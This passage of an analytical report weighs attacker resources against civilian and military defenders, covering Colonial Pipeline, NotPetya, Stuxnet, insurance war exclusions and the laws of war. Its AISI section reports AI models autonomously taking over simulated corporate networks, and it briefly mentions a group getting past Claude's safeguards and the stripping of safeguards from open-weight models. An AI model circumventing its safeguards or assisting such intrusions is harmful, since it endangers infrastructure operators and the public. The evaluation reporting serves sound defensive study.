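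None of this shows that the bombed buildings served the American military. RUSI says that Amazon hosts Maven, and Amazon shares a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but neither fact establishes that the military work was done in those buildings. The United States requires cloud providers to keep military data on American soil or American bases unless it grants special permission. The lawyers at Just Security, quoted in the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, knew of no such permission for the Gulf sites. Kahn writes that nobody knows whether the strikes affected any American military computing.

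Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud that hosted Gulf banks was also processing targeting data, and that American policy had made the data centres dual-use. The reports it relies on show that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud and that the military used Claude, but not that Claude ran in Dubai or Bahrain. Classified work was more likely to be running elsewhere.

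On the public evidence, Amazon is a dual-use company, but its Gulf data centres were civilian buildings. All the confirmed losses fell on civilian customers. This assessment would change if evidence emerged that the Pentagon had moved work out of the Gulf sites after 1 March, or that the sites had a permit to store military data. Either finding would also strengthen the legal argument for treating the sites as military objectives. An expert quoted by The Intercept (2026) thought that status could extend to an entire dual-use building.

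The distinction between civilian and military adversaries may matter little to Amazon's other customers. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres have no sticker saying they hold military data, and that to Iran Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". An enemy that can't tell what data a building holds will judge it by its owner. A Bahraini shop that kept its accounts in an Amazon data centre therefore faced a military adversary because of contracts Amazon had signed in Washington.

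### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Some strategists expect states to attack AI to stop a rival from building something too powerful, a reason Iran did not give. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

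If one country is close to building superintelligence, its rivals have a strong motive to stop the project, because they must fear that the country will either dominate them or lose control of the system and harm everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the rivals also have the means. Rivals could spy on the project, secretly spoil its training, attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every government expects this, none will rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. They recommend steps to keep it stable, such as building large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

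Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, doubts in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that threats can stop the development of superintelligence. She points out that a threat has to be clear to work, but no one can describe a future superintelligence precisely or name a reliable sign that a rival is about to reach it. Development may also be gradual, with no line that a state visibly crosses. Even a working model gives no military advantage until armed forces learn to use it.

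Lonergan's other objection is that if everybody believes the prize is enormous, no threat may be big enough to deter the builder. Let G be what the builder gains by finishing, D what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and s the chance that they do. The builder should go ahead if (1 − s) × G > s × D, or s < G / (G + D). If the gain equals the loss, a 50 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter. If the gain is 20 times the loss, the builder should go ahead unless the chance is above about 95 percent. Believing the prize is enormous gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project, but it also gives the builder a reason to accept the risk. (The numbers are invented, and neither Lonergan nor Hendrycks and his co-authors use this formula.)

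Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that rivals would keep attacking until the project failed, which pushes s towards 1, or that they would threaten something the builder values more than its data centres, which raises D. Lonergan partly agrees. She thinks a credible threat to the power supplies, chips and data centres that AI depends on might influence a rival's decisions, but that deterring particular military uses of AI is more realistic than deterring its development.

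The Gulf offers a rough test. Iran showed that it could hit data centres there and threatened to hit more, but EnterpriseAM reports that work on over $100 billion of AI projects in the region has generally continued despite higher insurance costs. The UAE is considering spreading a planned campus across the country, and Reuters reported that it was also looking at underground and blast-resistant buildings. If others do the same, sabotage will become harder, which would weaken a theory that depends on it being easy.

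It is only a rough test, because Iran's demands concern how companies use AI, and it wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned governments and investors in the region to give nothing to AI or data companies that aid attacks on Iran. That is closer to the deterrence Lonergan finds plausible, though she also warns that private firms may not want what their governments want. Amazon has said it remains committed to customers in both countries, and it has not announced any change to its military work.

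No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project in peacetime to keep it from succeeding. The distillation campaigns suggest a motive for leaving such projects alone, since Chinese companies were learning from the American models and could not have continued if someone had destroyed them. That motive would disappear if the American companies stopped the copying, or if one of them kept a new system private.

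## Whether attacker resources predict the harm done

Iran could put Amazon's data centres out of action because it had drones and missiles, but the people who took over at least 75 Unitronics controllers needed little more than a list of default passwords. If resources were the real difference between opponents, a defender who knew an attacker's budget could roughly predict the damage. Simple arithmetic helps to check this by separating the budget from the other factors that affect the outcome.

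### A formula for expected harm

For each attacker, multiply the chance that it attacks a target in a given year by the chance that the attack succeeds and by the damage a success would do. Then add up the results for all the attackers:

H(t) = Σ p(a, t) × s(c, d) × D(t)

H(t) is the expected yearly harm to target t, and p(a, t) is the chance that attacker a goes after it. The chance of success, s, depends on the attacker's capacity c and the target's defence d, and D(t) is the damage. Intent mostly affects p, capability affects c, and access depends largely on d.

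Suppose there are two attackers, a criminal gang at OC3 on RAND's scale and a state that mounts OC4 operations. An attacker two or more levels above the defence succeeds 90 percent of the time. One level above, it succeeds 60 percent of the time; at the same level, 20 percent; one level below, 5 percent; and further below, 1 percent. (These figures and all the others in this example are invented.)

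| Target | Defence | Chance the gang attacks | Chance the state attacks | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small water utility | SL1 | 10% | 10% | $20 million |
| Moderation classifier | SL2 | 100% | 100% | $1 million |
| Frontier model's weights | SL3 | 5% | 20% | $100 million |
| Army logistics tool | SL4 | 0% | 50% | $40 million |

For the model weights, the gang adds 0.05 × 0.2 × $100 million = $1 million a year and the state adds 0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million = $12 million, so the expected harm is $13 million a year. The next table gives the totals for all four targets, in millions of dollars, and shows how they change when one thing changes at a time.

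| Target | Starting case | State at OC3 | State at OC5 | AI laboratory and army swap defences | War: state certain to attack the utility and the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| Moderation classifier | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model weights | 13 | 5 | 19 | 4.3 | 13 |
| Army logistics tool | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Moving the state from OC3 to OC5 raises its budget limit a thousandfold. The expected harm to the army's tool rises from $1 million to $12 million, which moves it from last place to second. The expected harm to the water utility doesn't change, because even OC3 attackers get in 90 percent of the time. Extra money helps an attacker most when the defence is close to the attacker's own level.

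If the laboratory and the army swap defences, the army's tool ranks above the model weights. In the war case, the water utility rises from third to first, although no attacker has become richer or more skilled.

The example is heavily simplified. Its 10 percent yearly chance of attack is far too high for an average water district, so the figure suits a utility that supplies a port or a naval base. An "attack" on a moderation classifier means a campaign to get past it, not a break-in. Dollars are a poor measure of an army's losses. The formula treats intent and capacity as separate, but a state that cares more about a target will spend more on it.

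### Colonial Pipeline

On 29 April 2021 an intruder logged in to the network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through its remote-access system. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, which investigated the break-in, told a House committee that the intruder used an employee's username and password. The old access profile didn't require a one-time code. Dark Reading reported that Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told senators that the password was complicated and that the company didn't know how the attackers had obtained it.

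Colonial discovered the attack on 7 May. The FBI blamed DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia that rented out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial's pipeline runs from Texas to New York and carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021).

Colonial's own operations supervisor halted the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to its control computers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The pipeline carried no fuel for five days according to the Senate committee, and six according to Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023). Drivers ran short of petrol, and an emergency declaration covered 17 states and Washington, DC. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice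 Department recovered, according to North State Journal's *Cybersecurity Colonial Pipeline* (2021).

The ransomware group DarkSide got into Colonial Pipeline by a route so easy that a thousand-person OC5 team could hardly have found an easier one. *The Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (Easterly and Fanning, 2023), published on the second anniversary of the attack by Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, and Tom Fanning, an energy executive, quotes the American intelligence agencies' judgement that China was almost certainly able to disrupt oil and gas pipelines. It also describes the lines of cars at petrol stations that the ransomware attack had already caused. DarkSide said afterwards that it wanted money and didn't mean to cause problems for society.

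The Colonial Pipeline attack is famous partly because it was unusual. Criminals lock up the files of thousands of companies, and very few of those attacks interrupt a region's fuel supply. A state that wanted to stop the pipeline during a war could also have done more harm by choosing the week and damaging the control equipment, so that a restart took far longer than five days. Resources can therefore raise the damage as well as the chance of success, but the formula treats the damage, D, as fixed.

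### Flaws that defenders already knew about

Well-resourced attackers often use weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. In 2025, the NSA and its foreign partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws, and said they had not seen the hackers use any unknown ones. In 2022, American agencies published a list of the 20 known flaws that Chinese state hackers had exploited most since 2020.

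The costliest state cyber attack on record also depended partly on an old flaw. In June 2017 Sandworm released NotPetya, a program that wiped computers around the world. Sandworm got it into Ukrainian companies by hijacking updates to a tax program, which took skill. NotPetya then spread in part through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. A White House official later estimated the damage at $10 billion. Installing the fix would have slowed the program, though it could also spread with stolen passwords.

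No agency has published the share of state break-ins that rely on known flaws, and a count would probably overstate it, because investigators recognise familiar methods more easily than new ones. Some evidence points to greater use of unknown flaws. Volt Typhoon's operators used at least four through Silent Train. In the same month that DarkSide logged in to Colonial, researchers reported that suspected Chinese state-backed hackers had used an unknown flaw in a remote-access product to enter government agencies, defence companies and banks. American and allied agencies found that attackers of all kinds had first exploited most of 2023's most commonly abused flaws before a fix existed, unlike in 2022.

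This mixed record fits the Defense Science Board's expectation that advanced attackers try simple methods first.

### Stuxnet

Some harm does need a state. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet, so the program probably arrived on USB sticks. It used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, and its makers signed parts of it with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies to make it look like legitimate software.

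Stuxnet searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. When it found one, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, though neither has officially acknowledged doing so.

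Only a state could do this because of the knowledge, access and equipment it took, not the number of staff. Researchers at the security company Symantec estimated that writing the program took five to ten core developers about six months, plus others to test and manage the work. That headcount is close to OC3. But the makers also needed detailed knowledge of a secret plant, someone to carry the program inside and, according to press reports, centrifuges of the same type to practise on. A criminal gang could have hired the programmers but would have had great trouble getting the rest.

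The use of a previously unknown software flaw is a less reliable sign of a state-backed attacker than it was in 2010. In 2023 the criminal gang Cl0p used such a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

Stuxnet is good evidence that resources decide which targets an attacker can reach. It is weaker evidence that they decide how much harm follows, since that expensive operation broke about 1,000 centrifuges in one plant, while a stolen password led to fuel shortages along much of the US East Coast. Stuxnet's makers wanted a narrow effect and spent resources on control. In Maschmeyer's terms, they gave up speed, and probably some intensity, to get it.

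### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Both arguments assume that skill is expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has been measuring how much skill a model can supply. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take them over without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range where an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. A later range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separate domains, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for intruders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra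 solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The table gives the published results.

| Range | Tested | Model | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: about 20 machines, weak defences | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | By May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
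| Cooling Tower: a range built around operational technology | By May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened, no planted route | By November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen none of these behaviours in its earlier ranges.

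At the median price, the $1,000 budget that RAND gives an amateur would pay for five runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. In RAND's 2025 experiment, novices with AI chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder hacking puzzles. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude models that could run commands themselves. With simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge, the models solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

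### What a simulation leaves out

Some features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than a real one. No security team was watching, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The models had no login, but Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI's researchers described this position as "assumed compromise".

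In other ways the test was harder for the models, because the simulated network lacked weaknesses that real companies have, such as employees who click on malicious links, old machines that nobody maintains and passwords stored in the wrong places. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks the models could do better with more money or better supporting software, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

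Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 78 percent, since a model with that rate would succeed all twelve times about one time in twenty. All the runs were on the same network, so they show that the models beat it reliably but are little evidence of how many others the models could beat.

Haigh's reading of the result seems about right. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

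There is less evidence for utilities. Cooling Tower is the test range most similar to a waterworks, and like The Last Ones, it had no active defenders and gave the model a foothold at the start. Mythos Preview first failed there in the office part of the network, before it reached the industrial equipment.

### If state-level skill becomes cheap

Companies that sell access to AI models block requests for help with break-ins, so an attacker needs either a way past the safeguards, which the Chinese group GTG-1002 found with Claude in 2025, or a model that has none. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long run on one cyber range cost an estimated $46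 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with a closed model of similar ability. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

That forecast could be wrong. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its July results whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps that closed models made in the spring. Its estimates of the pace have also changed a lot. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could handle was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models had already exceeded that trend.

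In the invented example, the state's share of the expected harm falls if amateurs become more skilled. Adding 100 amateurs at OC1 to the starting case, each with a 1 percent chance a year of attacking any given target, raises the expected harm to the model weights from $13 million to $14 million, of which the state accounts for 86 percent. If AI then lifts all the amateurs to OC3, they account for $20 million and the state's share falls to 36 percent, although the state is as dangerous as before. The water utility's total rises from $7.6 million to $21.6 million, and the state never accounted for most of it.

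Defenders can use the same models. If the laboratory raised its defence by one level, to SL4, its expected harm would fall to about $9 million, less than before the amateurs improved. If the utility went from SL1 to SL2, it would still face $15 million in expected harm, roughly twice the earlier figure, because its defence would still be below every attacker's level.

States would keep some advantages. A language model can't supply centrifuges to practise on, recruit someone inside a plant or give hackers legal protection, and few criminals would maintain access for five years without trying to make money from it. These advantages matter most against the best-protected targets and in long preparation for a war. On an ordinary company network, a defender could no longer tell from the quality of an attack that a state was behind it. An opponent's aims would then predict the harm better than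 its resources. That would support the view that armies face a different kind of enemy, provided that aims do differ between the civilian and military sectors.

An early sign of the change would be criminal gangs regularly breaking into networks that have up-to-date software and a second login step. DarkSide didn't need that much skill to get into Colonial Pipeline.

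## Who must defend civilian systems against a state

If cheap AI tools let a criminal gang attack as skilfully as a foreign government, a power company's engineers may be unable to tell the two apart. The difference would still matter to the company's lawyers and insurers. The company may have no duty to prepare for an enemy government's attack, no insurance payout afterwards and no right to hack back. People can therefore accept that civilian and military systems face the same attackers and still believe that the two sectors differ, because their defenders differ.

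### Nuclear plants and enemies of the United States

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He wanted the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, to consider the risk over the plant's whole working life, from 1970 to 2011. The Commission refused, and in September 1967 it made the refusal a general rule.

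The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over licensing, still applies that rule as 10 CFR 50.13. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts applicants from adding design features or other measures specifically to protect a plant from attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a government or anyone else. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, contained the same exemption in May 2026.

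In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule and described the Commission's reasons for it. The Commission argued that a private company couldn't predict how an enemy would attack, or design a reactor to survive every modern weapon. It said that defending the country was the military's job and that the whole nation shared the risk. It also said that much of the relevant information was secret, and that public hearings were a bad place to discuss the rest.

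The judges agreed that Congress had expected applicants to guard against their own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984. They thought that requiring applicants to prove more could make civilian nuclear power impossible. The Commission had also noted that its reasons applied to other structures vital to the economy, so the argument also covers dams and refineries.

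The exemption is limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the NRC still sets security requirements against sabotage that could release radiation. Since 2009 the NRC has also required plants to protect their important computers from hackers. Operators must be able to defeat attacks up to a fixed strength, the "design basis threat". The NRC defines this threat by the attackers' skills, weapons and methods, so guards don't need to know who sent the attackers. In practice, the operator handles attackers up to that strength and the government is responsible for the rest, which is close to what people who rank attackers by resources would recommend.

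The Commission's reasons also apply better to bombers than to hackers. A Cuban bomber would have had to get past American radar and fighter aircraft, but the Air Force doesn't stop a foreign hacker from reaching a plant's firewall. It may be impossible to build a reactor that could survive every bomb, but a second login step is cheap and works against both criminals and spies. The argument that defense is impractical is still strong for the best-resourced attackers, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could keep them out with standard products, but it is weak for the simple methods that states often use first.

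### Merck, NotPetya and the war exclusion

NotPetya, Sandworm's data-wiping program, reached the American drug company Merck on 27 June 2017 through its office in Ukraine. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the program infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed a total of $1.4 billion on its property insurance, which covered every risk that the policies didn't exclude.

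Most of the insurers still in the case by 2023 had refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were disputing about $700 million.

The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. A trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021, and appeal judges rejected it in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a non-military company selling accounting software to non-military customers didn't qualify, whoever had launched it. They therefore did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

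The older cases that the judges discussed did not depend on whether the victim was a civilian, so this ruling gives less support than it seems to for the view that the target's sector matters more than the attacker. After a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania in 1915, New York courts held that a passenger's death was due to war, so his insurer didn't have to pay. An insurer also avoided paying for a milk-processing plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during the Vietnam War. In both cases, a military operation caused a civilian loss.

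The judges said NotPetya fell "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict". That is debatable, because Russia was backing armed separatists in eastern Ukraine at the time and Sandworm had attacked through software used by companies in Ukraine. Judges who gave more weight to that war might have sided with the insurers. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that an English court might well reach a different conclusion.

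The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but never decided it. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that the parties settled just before oral argument. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential.

### The exclusions that Lloyd's required

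In August 2022, before the appeal was decided, the London insurance market Lloyd's told its insurers to put an exclusion for state-backed attacks in every standalone cyber policy from March 2023. Turk (2024), the chief underwriting officer of Lloyd's, explains in the bulletin *State backed cyber attack wordings* that a state may want to disrupt another state's ability to function, so its attack could hit many policyholders at once.

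In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 2 percent chance a year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $200 million in a typical year and almost never more than twice that. If the losses all come from a single attack that hits every customer once in 50 years, the average is still $200 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion when the attack comes and may go bankrupt. Turk accepts that many state attacks do not carry this risk and that some attacks without state backing do.

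Lloyd's sorts the clauses into seven types:

| Type | What the policy leaves out | Status for new insurance policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyber attacks | Allowed |
| 2 | Attacks that are part of a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As type 2, but pays for non-war losses outside the impaired state | Allowed |
| 4 | As type 3, but also pays for wartime losses outside the warring states | Banned since January 2025 |
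| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but judges impairment by whether a state responds with force and how much infrastructure suffers | Allowed |
| 6 | Weaker wording that Lloyd's permitted temporarily | Banned once the permission expires |
| 7 | No clause, or one that breaks the rules | Banned since July 2024 |

LMA's *Cyber war clauses*, a web page of the Lloyd's Market Association, still referred to these requirements in August 2026.

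If Merck had held a type 3 policy in 2017, its payout would have depended on whether NotPetya was part of Russia's war in Ukraine. If it was, Merck would have received nothing. Otherwise, Merck could probably have claimed for losses at its American factories, though perhaps not at its Ukrainian office. A type 1 policy would have excluded all these losses, provided the insurers could show that Russia was responsible.

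A Minnesota town with a type 2 policy would face a similar argument over the water attacks of July 2026. The attacks did not come close to stopping the United States from functioning, so the town would have a good claim unless the insurer could show that Iran had attacked as part of the war. That would be hard while American intelligence agencies hadn't reached a definitive conclusion. Simmons & Simmons notes that the insurer usually has to prove who was responsible, which can take a long time, while the victim needs money immediately. Insurers may pay for the emergency response before arguing about the rest.

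These clauses are largely untested in court, and many insurers outside Lloyd's still use wording close to what they used before the Second World War. But under some of these clauses, an insurer could treat two towns with identical damage differently because a gang hacked one and a government hacked the other. An army doesn't have this problem because taxpayers replace what it loses.

### When an army may attack a power plant or a data centre

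Once a war begins, the enemy may not lawfully attack civilian operators as it may attack armies. Operators lose this protection if the enemy can show that their property is a military objective.

Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a legal primer published in July 2026, explains how lawyers apply the two-part test of an object's contribution to military action and the advantage of damaging it. An attacker has to judge each object separately at the time of the attack, so Ukraine can't treat Russia's whole energy sector as a target. Unlike a tank, a power plant is never a military objective by its nature, but it can become one through its use. A plant that supplies a command centre meets the first part of the test even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. When the military use ends and nobody has good reason to expect it to resume, the plant becomes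 civilian again.

These rules don't depend on who the attacker is or how much money it has, and they apply equally to the country that started the war and the one it invaded. They don't depend on whether property is public or private either, so a privately owned warehouse full of drone parts can be a target and a ministry's museum may not be.

Governments disagree about which economic targets count as military objectives. The United States includes objects that help an enemy sustain a war, which could make an oil well or terminal a lawful target if its exports pay for the war. Most states and legal experts reject this view because it would cover almost any profitable business, so they might consider the same well or terminal civilian.

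It is illegal to attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes two ways of applying this rule to a shared building. Suppose 95 of a data centre's 100 servers belong to banks and shops, and five process military intelligence. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as the target, so an attacker needn't count the loss of the 95 servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count that loss, and must consider hitting only the five military servers if that is feasible. On either view, the attacker must count injuries to people inside and damage to neighbouring buildings. If the military keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site brings less military advantage, so the civilian harm is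 harder to justify.

An attacker that is unsure whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian, so Iran could not lawfully strike the Gulf data centres to find out whether the enemy's military used them.

Some civilian objects have extra protection. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, forbids attacks meant to deprive civilians of drinking water and restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations that could release dangerous forces. ICRC's *Dangerous forces* (2022) adds that an attacker unsure whether a nuclear plant is civilian must presume that it is. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined the treaty, but customary law requires them to take particular care around nuclear plants. American reactor owners don't have to design for an enemy attack, so they rely partly on the enemy obeying the law.

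Russia's bombing of the Ukrainian grid shows how little the laws of war can do to protect civilian systems. These laws also apply only in armed conflict, which excludes most of what Volt Typhoon has done, and lawyers disagree about whether a hack that breaks nothing physical counts as an attack. Giorgou and Zeith (2023), legal advisers at the ICRC, point out that losing an essential service can harm people long afterwards and across borders, so a narrow definition of attack would leave out a lot of suffering.

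The treaty also requires the defending government to keep military objectives away from civilians and their property, as far as feasible. A defence ministry that rents space in a commercial data centre increases the danger to the other customers, who usually can't know that it is there.

### The attackers that AI companies plan for

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which attackers they try to keep out. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy was to protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. The policy excluded state programmes that targeted the company specifically, for instance with new methods or a recruited employee. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to such attackers' ability to do harm.

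In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyber attacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI listed security controls for its riskier models but did not promise that they would stop a particular class of attacker. None of the three companies claimed that it could withstand a leading state's top-priority operation. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 versions show what they were willing to promise then, but not how good their defences are now.

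Like the Atomic Energy Commission, Anthropic excluded attackers that it didn't think a private company had to plan for. But the Commission was a public regulator, and it named the armed forces and security agencies as responsible for defending against those attackers. An AI company that excludes the strongest states can't assign anyone else to stop them.

Better protection may now be possible for one part of the job, running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for this work and argues that companies could build them with proven technology. The design includes data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. The proposal is still a plan, and RAND recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. The buildings would also need limited connections, fixed software and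 tight control over who enters. A defence ministry could accept those restrictions more easily than a company whose customers expect a chatbot to work on their phones.

### A water district and a military network

A small water utility, with its one to three technicians, is much less able than an AI company to defend itself against a state. When the American military's cyber force reached full strength in 2018, it had 133 teams and about 6,000 people, many of them assigned to defend military networks.

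US law requires little of water utilities. A 2018 act requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, but sets no standard for defending against a foreign state. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected waterworks. Several states and water associations challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. In May 2024 the agency reported that over 70 percent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of the existing law.

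The utility also can't legally strike back. American law makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, with no exception for victims of hacking, and bills to create one have failed. The ban makes good practical sense because the last relay in a Silent Train connection is in the United States, so an engineer who attacked the apparent source of an intrusion might disable a family's router.

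The military can do more, because in 2018 Congress authorised it to respond in foreign cyberspace to sustained campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran against the American government or people. But a central command holds this power, and the officer who runs an air base's network can't normally use it on his own. Like the utility's manager, he has to ask someone else to retaliate, although he is more likely to get a quick answer.

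Some people think government help already narrows the gap between civilian defenders and state attackers. Congress has authorised the US military to respond to cyber campaigns against civilians. American newspapers reported that on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, the military cut off the internet access of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts. The FBI got a court's permission to disable the KV Botnet, which a water utility could not have done itself. In Ukraine, the government's computer emergency team worked with the security company ESET to stop a blackout that attackers had planned for April 2022.

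The Ukrainian case is the strongest of these because the help arrived before the damage. But it involved a national grid in a country at war, and a government can't give 100,000 water districts the same attention. Volt Typhoon had other networks after it lost the botnet, so the takedown gave its victims more time at most.

Littleton, the small Massachusetts utility, received outside help in peacetime. The FBI alerted it in November 2023, and federal agencies and Dragos then assisted it, but the intruders had already been in its network for more than 300 days. The state Army National Guard network that Salt Typhoon broke into had the backing of the armed forces, yet the hackers had access for about nine months, from March to December 2024. Two cases involving different groups can't establish an average, but they suggest that military staff and intelligence don't guarantee finding a patient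 state intruder much sooner than a small town does.
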